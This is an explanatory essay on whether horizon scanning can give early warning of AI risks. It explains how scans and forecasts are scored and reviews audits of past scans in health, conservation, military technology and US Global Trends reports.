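# Can horizon scanning reliably detect emerging AI risks before they arrive?

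## What horizon scanning is and how a warning can be scored

Horizon scanning is the systematic search of many sources for early signs of developments that may become important. Scanners read scientific papers, patents, news reports and blogs, go to conferences and question people who work in the field. They look for weak signals, which are early, ambiguous evidence that something may be changing. *Models of Horizon Scanning* (Cuhls, Erdmann and colleagues, 2015), a study for the European Commission, describes the purpose as gaining lead time, the interval between a usable warning and the harm. Conservation scientists publish a scan every year, Britain has a national scanning centre for health technology, and Singapore's government runs its own scanning programme. Horizon scanning is part of foresight, the wider practice of exploring possible futures, which also includes scenario writing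 and usually gives no probabilities.

Governments have a practical reason to ask whether horizon scanning can reliably detect emerging AI risks before they arrive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), mentions early warning systems as one thing that may ease the dilemma.

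People who write about AI policy differ in how much they worry about acting too early and waiting too long. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) grants that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but rejects waiting for more evidence where the harm would be severe. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, worry more about delay. They cite the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for better evidence helped to delay regulation and protect industry.

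False alarms also do harm. In 1976 the United States carried out a mass immunisation against a swine flu that did not recur. The European Environment Agency counted this as a false alarm in its second study of late lessons from early warnings. According to PreventionWeb, a site on disaster risk, the agency examined 88 alleged false alarms and found only four clear ones. This is weaker evidence for heeding every warning than it may seem, because the agency counted a false alarm only where a government had regulated as a precaution and the regulation later proved unnecessary. As a commentary from Cambridge Network points out, an alarm that campaigners raised and officials ignored could not qualify, and the agency set other cases aside because "the jury is still out".

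### How a scan works

According to *Horizon Scanning* (Bengston, Mauno and Hujala, 2024), most scans share four steps: scoping, collecting, analysing and communicating. Analysis usually means filtering a long list and then ranking what is left. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) describes one scan in unusual detail. The scan followed a seven-stage procedure that the zoologist William Sutherland and colleagues had developed, a variant of the Delphi method. In a Delphi exercise, experts make anonymous judgements over repeated rounds and see the group's answers between rounds.

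The organisers first limited the scope to issues in biological engineering that could substantially affect global society over roughly the next 20 years. They also had to decide how broad an issue should be, because a topic like "regulation of bioengineering" tends to outscore a specific one but is too vague and familiar to inform decisions. So they sent round one example framed at five levels of breadth. It ranged from level 1 (research that could serve both good and harmful ends), which was too broad, to level 5 (a single symposium about a pause on "gain-of-function" experiments, which give microbes new abilities), which was too narrow. They asked for issues near level 3, such as the changing regulation of those experiments.

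Each of the 27 participants then consulted colleagues and submitted short summaries of two to five issues. The organisers merged duplicates, leaving 70 issues, then removed the names and sent the full list to everyone. Participants scored each issue from 1 to 1000 for suitability, which combined plausibility, novelty and potential impact, and noted whether they had already heard of it.

Raw scores of this kind mislead, since some people mark generously and others harshly. The organisers therefore converted every score x into a Z score:

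z = (x − m) / s

Here m is the participant's average score and s is the standard deviation of their scores. Someone who averages 600 with a standard deviation of 100 and gives an issue 700 has expressed the same enthusiasm as someone who averages 300 with a standard deviation of 50 and gives it 350, because both scores become z = 1. The organisers ranked the issues by average z-score, let participants keep favourites that were about to be dropped, and ended with a shortlist of 34.

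Two or three participants investigated each shortlisted issue. They were generally not experts in it, and none of them had proposed it. At a workshop in Cambridge in November 2016, the group discussed every issue and scored it again in private. The group kept the top 20, except that it merged one issue into another and voted to replace brain–machine interfaces, which it judged to be outside the field. The article appeared in November 2017, with the issues sorted by whether they were expected to matter within five years, in five to ten years, or later. Wintle and colleagues acknowledge that the choice was subjective and reflects the views of researchers in Britain and the United States.

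The annual conservation scan works in much the same way. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues describe the most recent one in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*. Its 26 participants consulted about 700 people, received 96 issues, scored 88, discussed 35 and chose 15. They treated an issue as too well known if more than 55% of participants had heard of it, although participants could argue for keeping one. They also left out that year's cuts to research and aid budgets because these were already happening and widely discussed. A risk may therefore be missing from the list because the panel never thought of it or because it was too well known, and only the first is a failure of the scan.

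Both scans were exploratory, meaning that participants looked for issues few people had noticed. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, contrast this with issue-centred scanning, in which people look for further signals that an already named issue is, or is not, emerging. Their chapter describes an Australian system that does a good deal of issue-centred scanning for animal and plant diseases. Its software uses search terms such as "outbreak" or the name of a virus to gather online reports, and registered users sort the results. It once found a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from an affected farm in France. Analysts then found that oyster businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad, and the Australian government began to decontaminate all used aquaculture equipment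 on arrival.

A single project can use both approaches, starting with a broad search and then closely monitoring what it finds. But the two fail in different ways. Keyword searches require some idea of what to look for, so a system that tracks AI-assisted cyberattacks very well may not help detect a kind of harm that has no name yet.

### A list of issues and a probability

Either kind of scan produces a list of issues, each with some text on why it may matter. Structured forecasting produces a probability for a resolvable question, one with a deadline and criteria clear enough for somebody to settle the answer later. For instance, the 2017 list includes new approaches to gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance allows. A forecaster would need a more specific question, such as "Will a national regulator approve the open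 release of a gene-drive mosquito before 2030?", and might answer 20%. Anyone could score that forecast in 2030, but to score the issue as the panel wrote it, they would first have to decide which events would count.

In 2016 the conservation scan's panel listed artificial superintelligence as an issue. Ten years later Sutherland and colleagues reported that it had "undergone a rapid development", but they mostly described the use of AI for tasks such as identifying species and processing images and sound. A reader could call the 2016 entry prescient, or object that species identification is not superintelligence. Because the entry had no deadline and no criteria, readers have no way to settle the question.

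Forecasting does not replace scanning, because someone has to think of a question before anyone can forecast the answer, and that is the scanner's job. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland argue that decision-makers benefit most from combining scanning to find an issue, analysis to put it in context, and forecasting to estimate the chances. They suggest that combining disease surveillance with air traffic data might have helped people anticipate the arrival of West Nile virus in the United States in 1999. Accuracy matters even when the aim is to be prepared, because a government that prepares for the wrong things spends its money badly. Practitioners often say that scanning aims at preparedness rather than accuracy, as Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) puts it.

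### Scoring a warning

If someone reviews all the candidate developments some years after a scan and decides which proved important, each development falls into one of four cells.

| | Proved important | Did not prove important |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | a (hits) | b (false alarms) |
| Not flagged | c (misses) | d (rightly left out) |

Three measures follow from the table:

- Sensitivity = a / (a + c), the share of important developments that the panel flagged.
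- Specificity = d / (b + d), the share of unimportant developments that the panel left unflagged.
- Precision = a / (a + b), the share of flagged developments that proved important.

Meteorologists have long used the same table under other names. *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a guide from the World Meteorological Organization, works through an invented year of daily rain forecasts with 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 misses and 222 correctly forecast dry days. These counts give a sensitivity of 82/105 (78%), a specificity of 222/260 (85%) and a precision of 82/120 (68%).

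Those are respectable figures, but it rained on 29% of the days, and important developments are probably a much smaller share of what a scanner might flag. A lower base rate reduces precision. If 20 of 1,000 candidate developments will prove important, a scanner with the same sensitivity and specificity as the rain forecaster will flag about 16 of the 20, and also about 143 of the other 980. Precision falls from 68% to 10% only because important developments are rarer than rainy days. The overall share of correct calls is also a poor measure of skill, because someone who flagged nothing would be right about 980 of the 1,000.

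Filling in the table is the harder problem for real scans. A published list gives the flagged row. The misses are among the issues that the panel discarded and the much larger number that nobody submitted, and Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland say that researchers still need to study them. Precision is therefore much easier to estimate than sensitivity, even though a government worried about surprises most wants to know the sensitivity. The length of the list also limits sensitivity. If a panel publishes 20 issues because a busy official will read no more, and 40 important developments follow, its sensitivity cannot exceed 50%, however good its judgement.

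Poor reporting adds to the difficulty. In *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Fairweather and colleagues (2026) found no standard for reporting the methods of horizon scanning studies in health. They drafted a checklist and tried it on 17 reports from their own institution, Britain's national horizon scanning centre. Only 38% of the reports described a search strategy. None stated how certain the evidence was, and none reported missing data.

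Probabilities need a different measure, and the usual one is the Brier score. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability f and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, and a lower score is better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

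The score goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, was bothered that forecasters could do better under existing schemes by "playing the system" than by saying what they thought. The squared gap removes the temptation. If a forecaster really believes that the chance is p but states f, the score to expect is

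p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

and this is smallest when f equals p. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% can expect 0.21. Someone who believes 70% and says 100%, to sound decisive, can expect 0.30.

A score means little without a baseline. Brier's original version adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, which doubles the figures. On that scale, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19, while stating the observed frequency of rain, 30%, every time would have scored 0.42. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, is not enough, because a forecaster who always says 30% is perfectly calibrated here but cannot tell a wet day from a dry one.

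The Brier score is weakest for rare events, which are what people fear most from AI. If a disaster has a 1% chance each year, a forecaster who correctly says 1% can expect a score of 0.0099, and one who always says zero can expect 0.0100. The scores are nearly identical, but the second forecaster never gives a warning. WMO notes that deliberately warning too often can be justified when missing an event, such as fog at an airport, would have serious consequences, and that squared-error scores penalize this heavily.

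### What "reliable" would require

*Looking at the fringes of MedTech innovation*, a review of scanning for medical technology, calls horizon scanning "a reliable method" for informing decisions about new health technologies. For warnings about AI, horizon scanning should have to meet four criteria to be called reliable.

High sensitivity matters most, because a missed risk gets no preparation. Precision can be lower, and how much lower depends on the stakes. If a precaution costs C and would fully prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the chance that the warning is right exceeds C/L. At the 10% precision of the example above, the loss would have to be more than ten times the cost of the precaution. A study or a monitoring programme is easy to justify on those terms. A ban on a useful technology would need a much higher chance that the warning is right, or a very large loss.

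Lead time starts when someone who can act receives the warning, and it has to be longer than the response takes. The bioengineering panel met in November 2016 and published a year later. A year may be quick enough for a crop technology that needs a decade to mature, but it can be slow for AI. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that, within a year, the coding tasks AI agents could reliably complete had grown from those that take a programmer under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour.

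Finally, the warning needs enough detail to act on. Australian officials who read about the oyster virus knew what carried the disease and could disinfect it at the border, whereas an entry that reads "artificial superintelligence" gives an official no specific action to take. Adding detail tends to lower a warning's score on the other measures, because a specific warning can be wrong in more ways, and a panel can always get a good record by writing vaguely. Anyone who scores a scan therefore has to decide beforehand how closely an event must match the warning to count as a hit.

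## Scans in medicine, conservation and technology checked years later

Few people have gone back to an old scan and counted its true and false positives and its true and false negatives. Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, did so for the National Horizon Scanning Centre, which at the time gave Britain's health service early warning of new technologies. They knew of no earlier attempt to measure the accuracy of such a system. They treated the centre's predictions like diagnostic test results, counting a prediction that a technology would have an impact as a positive. The "true" answer was experts' judgement of the impact three to five years later.

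Sensitivity was 71% and specificity 73%, but precision was only 14%. Simpson and colleagues also gave the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged technologies that proved unimportant, which was 98%. Taken together, these figures imply a base rate of about 6%. For 1,000 technologies the result would look like this:

| | Proved important | Did not prove important | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
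| Flagged | 41 | 254 | 295 |
| Not flagged | 17 | 688 | 705 |

The centre would catch 41 of 58 important technologies and raise about six false alarms for each one it caught. This is better than chance, since 295 technologies picked at random would include only about 17 important ones. The 98% figure is only slightly above the base rate, since 94% of all the technologies proved unimportant.

The sensitivity is the least certain of these figures. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 92%, so the centre may have missed anywhere from 8% to 64% of important technologies. The published percentages and intervals fit a sample of about 118 technologies, in which seven proved important and the centre had flagged five of those seven. If it had missed one more, the sensitivity would have been 57%. The figure also leaves out any important technology that the centre's staff never noticed.

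Simpson and colleagues warn that expert opinion is an imperfect standard and may bias the results. When few technologies are important, even a small error rate among the experts can distort the measured sensitivity. If they wrongly rated 3% of the 942 unimportant technologies as important, they would add 28 technologies to the important group. The centre would have flagged about eight of these, so a true sensitivity of 71% would look like 57%. Sensitivity could also look too high if experts remembered the centre's warning and rated the technology higher because of it.

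### The same scan with a rarer harm

If analysts with the same skill look for something rarer, so that only 5 of 1,000 candidates will prove important, they will flag three or four of the five, along with about 269 of the other 995. Precision falls from 14% to about 1.3%.

This is the base-rate effect from the rain example again, and it is easiest to see in odds. A flag changes the odds that a candidate is important by a fixed factor:

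odds after the flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

For the British centre, the factor is 0.71/0.27, or about 2.6. It raises odds of 1 to 16 to about 1 to 6, the 14% that Simpson and colleagues found, but raises odds of 1 to 199 to only 1 to 76. The second case has far fewer important developments to find but almost as many false alarms, because nearly all the candidates are unimportant in both cases.

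Greater sensitivity would not help much, because even analysts who caught all five would have a precision of only 1.8%. Getting back to 14% would require cutting the false alarms from 269 to about 22, a specificity of about 98%. The same calculation applies to an automated filter, regardless of its speed.

If another panel of equal skill independently screened the 272 flagged candidates, precision would rise to about 3.4%, but only half of the important developments would pass both rounds. The gain in precision would probably be smaller in practice, because panels that read the same sources tend to make the same mistakes.

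At a precision of 1.3%, taking a precaution at every flag is worthwhile only if the precaution prevents a loss about 77 times its cost. Some AI risks could meet that test because the feared losses are so large. But a ministry that receives 76 false alarms for every true one may stop reading them, so follow-up on rare harms needs to be cheap enough to repeat many times.

### Other health scans

Other researchers have checked health forecasts, though mostly with weaker methods. In *Past speculations of the future*, Doos, Packer and colleagues (2016) found only two studies of accuracy in their initial search. In one, Douw and Vondeling examined how well oncologists judged the likely impact of new cancer drugs over five years. The oncologists were good at identifying drugs that would not matter but missed 37% of those that needed guidance, a sensitivity of 63%, close to the British centre's.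 In the other, Lerner and colleagues checked 20 predictions about four technologies, including robot-assisted surgery, and found five wrong.

Doos, Packer and colleagues (2017), in *Past speculations of future health technologies*, catalogued 685 technologies that 15 forecasting exercises had predicted between 1986 and 2010. They sorted the technologies by type, purpose and disease, but left it to later research to check how many predictions came true.

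Spain's RedETS programme scans for new health technologies other than drugs. Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning*, compared the 338 technologies it identified from 2016 to 2023 with the full assessments by Spanish agencies. In a preliminary analysis of the programme's main sources (the biomedical press, the PubMed database and industry), 31% of the technologies had received a full assessment. The review is one of the few to measure lead time, and it found that the programme had identified all of the assessed technologies three years before their full assessment.

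The 31% resembles a precision, but it counts full assessments rather than impacts. Officials order an assessment because a technology looks important, and the scan itself may have brought it to their attention, which would raise the figure. Technologies that the scanners found in 2022 or 2023 had little time to reach assessment, which lowers it. Puñal-Riobóo and colleagues do not report how many technologies reached a full assessment after the scanners had missed them. That number would be more useful than the 31%, and it could probably be found in the assessment records.

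Some health agencies measure agreement instead of outcomes. Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment*, followed 693 topics that England's current scanning centre sent to NICE, the body that advises the health service on which medicines to fund. NICE prioritised 94% of them, but this is little evidence of foresight, because both organisations applied the same selection rules to medicines already close to a licence. By November 2021, only 10% of the topics had led to published guidance. Many were still in progress, but about 20% had been abandoned or put on hold, mostly because the manufacturer withdrew its licence application or sent NICE no evidence.

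Singapore's horizon scanners identified 1,703 medical technologies from 2020 to 2023 and completed in-depth assessments of 20. Ng, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons*, report that 70% of the 20 fell within the top ten trends that a Canadian agency had listed in 2022. This is some reassurance that Singapore's choices were not unusual. But two agencies that read the same journals and hear from the same manufacturers can miss the same technologies, and a high rate of agreement would not reveal those omissions.

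### The first conservation scan after ten years

The health scans mostly track products on their way to market. The annual conservation scan has a harder task because its panel may choose anything that could affect biodiversity. Two of its organisers, Sutherland and Ockendon, explain in *Conservation issues on the horizon* that it began because conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental costs of biofuels before George W. Bush announced a biofuels programme in 2006 and the European Union followed with similar policies. They thought that someone who had been looking could have seen this coming.

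The panel's first list, made in 2009, had 15 issues. In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) followed each issue through the scientific literature and the news. They judged that five issues, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and mobile sensing, had produced widespread effects. Six had produced moderate effects, one a low effect, and three had not emerged.

The precision is 33% if only widespread effects count as a hit, and 73% if moderate effects count too. With only 15 issues, each figure is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. Later accounts can also describe the results more generously by choosing a lower threshold. Sutherland and Ockendon, for example, write that "almost all the issues" from 2009 had increased in importance, although the formal review put four of the 15 in its two lowest categories.

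The reviewers measured both the attention each issue received and its effects, which can differ. Synthetic meat had attracted a great deal of attention by 2019, but no country had yet approved the sale of meat grown from cells. The panel did much better with microplastics, which it chose when few conservationists were paying attention to them. Researchers later found them almost everywhere they looked.

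The scan's organisers helped write the review and had an interest in a high score, although they did report the failures, such as an entry on changes in denitrifying bacteria. They reviewed only the issues on the list. To estimate sensitivity as well, they would have needed a separate list of what became important for conservation between 2009 and 2019, preferably compiled by people who had not seen the scan.

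A scan can identify a hazard but miss its consequences. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* looks back at a scan from 2020, whose panel named the risk of diseases spreading from animals to people before the Covid-19 pandemic. The panel had not considered how such a pandemic would affect conservation. The scan would count as a hit if judged on whether it named the hazard, but might count as a miss if judged on whether it told park managers what to prepare for.

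### Long-range technology forecasts

Technology forecasts extend further into the future, and researchers who audit them report success rates from 14% to 89%. Most of that variation comes from differences in the scoring rules they use.

Albright (*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, 2002) re-examined 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" in 1967. Hines (*How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, 2009) graded 107 statements about 2025 from a book Hines co-wrote. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, 2013) compared forecasts made with different methods and over different time spans. Kott and Perconti (*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, 2018) collected forecasts of ground warfare in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a thriller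 by an army intelligence officer.

| Audit | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, forecast in 1967 for the years up to 2000 | A panel of eight judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% |
| Hines | 107 statements from 1997 about 2025 | A co-author judged in 2009 that the forecast was "on track" | 66% |
| Fye and colleagues | Forecasts for 11 or more years ahead | The event came close to the forecast year | 14% |
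| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, forecast in the 1990s for 2020 | Average grade from army scientists for whether the technology existed | 76% |

The 14% is so low because Fye and colleagues scored timing. As Kott and Perconti explain, a forecast counted as correct only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span, before or after the predicted year. A technology forecast in 1990 for 2010 had to appear between 2004 and 2016, so arrival in 2003 counted as a failure. Under the same rule, forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded 38% to 39% of the time. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late.

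Kott and Perconti used an easier test. They counted a forecast as fully true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had tested a complete system, put it on sale or used it in the field, even experimentally. Ten senior civilian scientists from the US Army graded the forecasts on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. If every forecast graded at least 0.5 counts as correct, the success rate is 81%. It rises to 89% if a forecast only has to have pointed to an area where research has advanced and continues, which is a very hard standard to fail. Kott and Perconti put the accuracy at "76% or better" in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), a summary for the NATO Defense College.

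They also simplified the original forecasts for their list. They dropped statements that were too vague to assess and removed the caveats from others, so that "it is possible, if sufficient progress is made" became "will be available". Removing caveats discards any information about confidence and could make a careful forecaster look worse. The list also includes contradictory forecasts, because they came from several writers. One expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another expected no such guns on ground or air platforms.

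Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that appeared by 2020 but that nobody on their list had forecast, which they regard as a more serious limitation. They write that failing to forecast a technology is as serious for an army as forecasting one that never appears, because an enemy may have the technology that was missed.

Hines's 66% is the least reliable figure in the table because he was grading his own book, about 15 years before its deadline, and "on track" could include forecasts that depended on a change in trends. One forecast had energy use per person in rich countries falling to 66% of its 1990 level. Hines wrote that this would not happen if present trends continued, but marked it "on track" because rising prices might change them. He also marked as "on track" a global currency, partly because of the euro, and the harvesting of Antarctic icebergs to water deserts. Neither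 happened by the deadline. When more than a dozen fellow futurists graded the same 107 forecasts on a five-point scale, their average was 3.42, compared with Hines's 4.05.

In a later post, Hines regraded Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations because he was surprised by how few Albright's panel had accepted. He found that 49% had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% had come close. He had passed a larger share of his own forecasts, 66%, though that was a different list and he graded it before its deadline. Kahn and Wiener had called their innovations "very likely", and if that meant a probability of 80% or 90%, they were badly overconfident.

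Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more, and concluded that audits like these teach very little. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast would be. Few forecasters gave probabilities, so nobody can tell whether a 50% success rate reflects good calibration or severe overconfidence. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since in most cases nobody had planned to check their predictions.

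The lack of a baseline is a deeper problem, because a forecaster can get a high score by choosing easy questions. Kott and Perconti's 76% would mean more if someone had asked ordinary officers the same questions in 1995. One audit they cite allows a rough comparison with chance. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 scenarios for mental health care and expected nine to happen and nine not to. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions, or 72%, had proved right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the forecasters probably had some skill, but 18 questions are too few to show how much.

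Open Philanthropy also commissioned a new audit from a member of Fye's team but was disappointed with it. The audit treated every forecast as a claim about when an event would first occur, which produced odd verdicts on statements that weren't about timing. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from it. These objections apply less to Simpson and colleagues, who had definite predictions in both directions and could compare them with a known base rate. Their main weakness was that they had so few important technologies to count.

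### Warnings that change the outcome

A good warning may prevent what it predicts, which would complicate even a perfect audit. Simpson and colleagues point out that horizon scanning in health exists largely to help control how new technologies spread, so it may itself reduce a technology's impact. Vanston, a forecasting consultant, writes that the best forecasts often never come true because decision makers act on them.

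Preventing impacts can greatly lower a scan's score. If officials responded to 20 of the 41 correct warnings in the table for 1,000 technologies well enough to prevent the impact, judges would later count 21 hits, 274 false alarms and the same 17 misses. Sensitivity would fall from 71% to 55% and precision from 14% to 7%, even though the scanners had been just as perceptive and their warnings more useful.

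Publishing a warning can also make it look more successful in later reviews. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* claims that earlier scans in the series had been influential. In their ten-year review, Sutherland and colleagues found that 12 conservation organisations had become more aware of most of the 2009 issues and more involved in them. If a scan leads scientists to study a topic and journalists to write about it, reviewers who measure success by papers and news stories will partly be measuring the scan's own influence.

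Practitioners who put preparedness before accuracy can argue that a warning may look wrong because it led people to prevent the harm. A US National Academies committee also argued, in *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. But forecasters can use the same reasoning to excuse any failed prediction. Anyone who claims that a warning prevented harm should be able to name who acted on it, what they did and why it would have worked. If nobody acted, the warning was wrong or premature.

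Kott and Perconti scored forecasts by whether a technology existed and ignored how widely armies had adopted it, because adoption depends on politics and war. A reviewer of AI warnings could likewise record separately whether a dangerous capability appeared and whether anyone was harmed. If the capability appeared without causing harm, the reviewer would look for a safeguard that explains why. This works less well for warnings that lead a developer not to build the system at all.

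### Which results could carry over to AI

The most encouraging result for AI is that forecasts about information technology have been more accurate than others. Albright's panel judged about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication correct, and fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to computers already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend. Fye and colleagues also found an advantage for computers and robotics, which they could not explain from their data. In Kott and Perconti's audit, forecasts about sensing, command and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection.

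AI has trends of this kind too, such as the growing length of the coding tasks that agents can complete, so forecasters can plausibly foresee many AI capabilities, at least in outline. But these audits scored technologies, and a risk also depends on what people do with them. Biofuels already existed in 2006, but a government's decision to promote them surprised conservationists. I expect AI scans to be similarly better at identifying a capability than at predicting who will misuse it or how a company will deploy it.

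The accuracy figures from medicine are harder to apply to AI. England's scanners can consult trial registries, meet manufacturers and search a database in which companies enter the medicines they are developing. In the period that Khan and colleagues studied, the scanners briefed NICE 17 to 20 months before they expected a medicine to be licensed, and companies' decisions still surprised them. People who misuse chatbots in new ways don't register their plans beforehand, so a scan for AI risks would probably have lower sensitivity than the British centre.

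The conservation scan is closer to a scan for AI risks, because its panel searches a wide field with no pipeline to watch. Its record suggests that such a panel can spot some important issues early. It also suggests inviting people with a good grasp of the wide range of new technologies, whom Sutherland and Ockendon say they have struggled to find.

Reviewers would also need to check AI scans sooner. Ten years was a suitable wait for microplastics, and three to five years for medical technologies, but by then an AI scan's methods and most of the systems it covered would be out of date. Organisers could still use the findings of a review done after one or two years, although reviewers would count some slow-moving risks as false alarms.

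## Government foresight reports and their effect on decisions

National foresight units write for presidents and ministers, who can do far more about a warning than a conservation panel can. Global Trends is one of the longest public records of such work. The US National Intelligence Council, a group of senior intelligence analysts, published it roughly every four years from 1997, timed for the start of a presidential term, when officials work out their strategy. The reports usually looked 15 to 20 years ahead. The target years 2010, 2015 and 2020 have passed, so anyone can now compare those editions with events.

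### How the council wrote Global Trends

*Global Trends 2010* (1997), the first edition of the National Intelligence Council's foresight series, grew out of conferences in autumn 1996 where the council met academics, journalists, business people and officials. The drafters said they wanted to present the "most likely consequences" of global trends for the main regions and states. They discussed alternative scenarios but mostly left them out, and they did not try to "forecast" surprises because they thought sharp breaks with the past were rare.

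The National Intelligence Council spent more than a year preparing *Global Trends 2015* (2000), the second edition of its foresight report. Staff began with two workshops on "drivers", the broad forces such as population and technology that they expected to shape events. They then held more than a dozen conferences with universities, think tanks and military colleges, and showed the draft to outside experts. In the report, the council expressed "fairly high confidence" in its projections of population and natural resources, but called the rest more speculative because they depended on what governments and societies would decide.

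The National Intelligence Council consulted hundreds of experts across five continents for the third edition of its foresight series, published in 2004. In the 2017 edition, the council explained that it kept the series unclassified partly because secret intelligence is of little use for looking more than a year or two ahead.

### Claims whose date has passed

The nine claims below come from these three editions. A journalist checked the two from the 2020 edition, among others, in Defense One's *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like*.

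| Target year | What the council wrote | What happened | Could a reader check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | The "transformation of North Korea and resulting elimination of military tensions" within 15 years | North Korea tested nuclear weapons and in 2010 shelled a South Korean island | Yes: wrong |
| 2010 | "Saddam Husayn will be gone" | A US-led invasion removed him in 2003 | Yes: right |
| 2010 | Mexico's ruling party "loses its dominance" | It lost the presidency in 2000 | Yes: right |
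| 2010 | A "de facto--if not de jure--Palestinian State" | Palestinians had limited self-rule | Depends on "de facto" |
| 2015 | World population "will be 7.2 billion" | About 7.4 billion | Yes: close |
| 2015 | South Africa's population would fall to 38.7 million | It rose to about 55 million | Yes: wrong |
| 2015 | Iraq "could also develop a nuclear weapon" | Invading forces found no active programme in 2003 | Hardly: "could" rules nothing out |
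| 2020 | North Korean missiles able to reach the United States "well before 2020" | North Korea tested intercontinental missiles in 2017 | Mostly: right |
| 2020 | Moscow regaining control over former Soviet states "seems improbable" | Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Partly: poor |

The claim about Saddam Hussein came true because the government the council advised invaded Iraq, so it shows little foresight. The error in the South African population figure is more instructive, because the council was most confident about population. The figure was off by 16 million people, partly because antiretroviral treatment later cut deaths from AIDS.

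The council also struggled to recognise a crisis that had already begun. Thailand had let its currency collapse in July 1997, and the resulting financial crisis was spreading through Asia when the council reissued the first edition that November. The council added a note that the edition's "overall analyses and judgments" still stood, and cited that year's economic trends in support. Three years later it acknowledged that it had not foreseen the crisis.

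Many of the council's other claims are so loosely worded that readers disagree about what it said. In the edition covering the years to 2015, published nine months before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the council wrote that adversaries might strike "on US soil" and that terrorists from the Middle East and Southwest Asia were the most likely to threaten the country. Yet the Washington Times (2012) called terrorism that edition's biggest miss and reported that the council never raised the possibility of an attack on American soil. The council gave no probability and no indication of the method, so an official could have read its warnings in January 2001 without changing any plans.

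The same edition contains what may be the best line in the series. A decade before the Arab uprisings of 2011, the council listed the "sudden rise of a Web-connected opposition" among developments that might change the outlook for individual Middle Eastern countries. It also listed the emergence of enlightened leaders, and gave readers no way to tell which of the two deserved more preparation.

The council thought Russia would most likely remain "internally weak". David Gordon, one of the report's main authors, stood by this after Russia had taken Crimea, arguing in an interview for Pavgi's *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015* that Russia was still a great power in decline. The EU Institute for Security Studies later judged that Russian actions in Ukraine and the Middle East had disproved the same passage.

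Defense One's check of the 2020 edition has a similar problem. Defense One judged that the council got six things right, three partly right and four wrong. One of the six comes from a fictional diary in which a UN secretary-general complains about "America Firster" groups, and one of the four comes from a scenario about a clash over Taiwan. The council had offered both as possibilities. If scenarios count as predictions whenever they resemble later events, a foresight unit can improve its record by writing more of them.

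### What the critics asked for

Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock, who study forecasting at the University of Pennsylvania, reviewed the series for *Foreign Policy* in 2012. In a passage reprinted in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting*, they doubt that anyone can predict events 15 to 20 years ahead much better than chance. They still want the council to assign "more explicit, testable, and accurate probabilities", because even a small gain in accuracy could matter a great deal for national security. Horowitz told The Washington Times that the most common error was using current conventional wisdom to predict the distant future. For instance, during the boom of the late 1990s, the council expected world growth to return to the rates of the 1960s.

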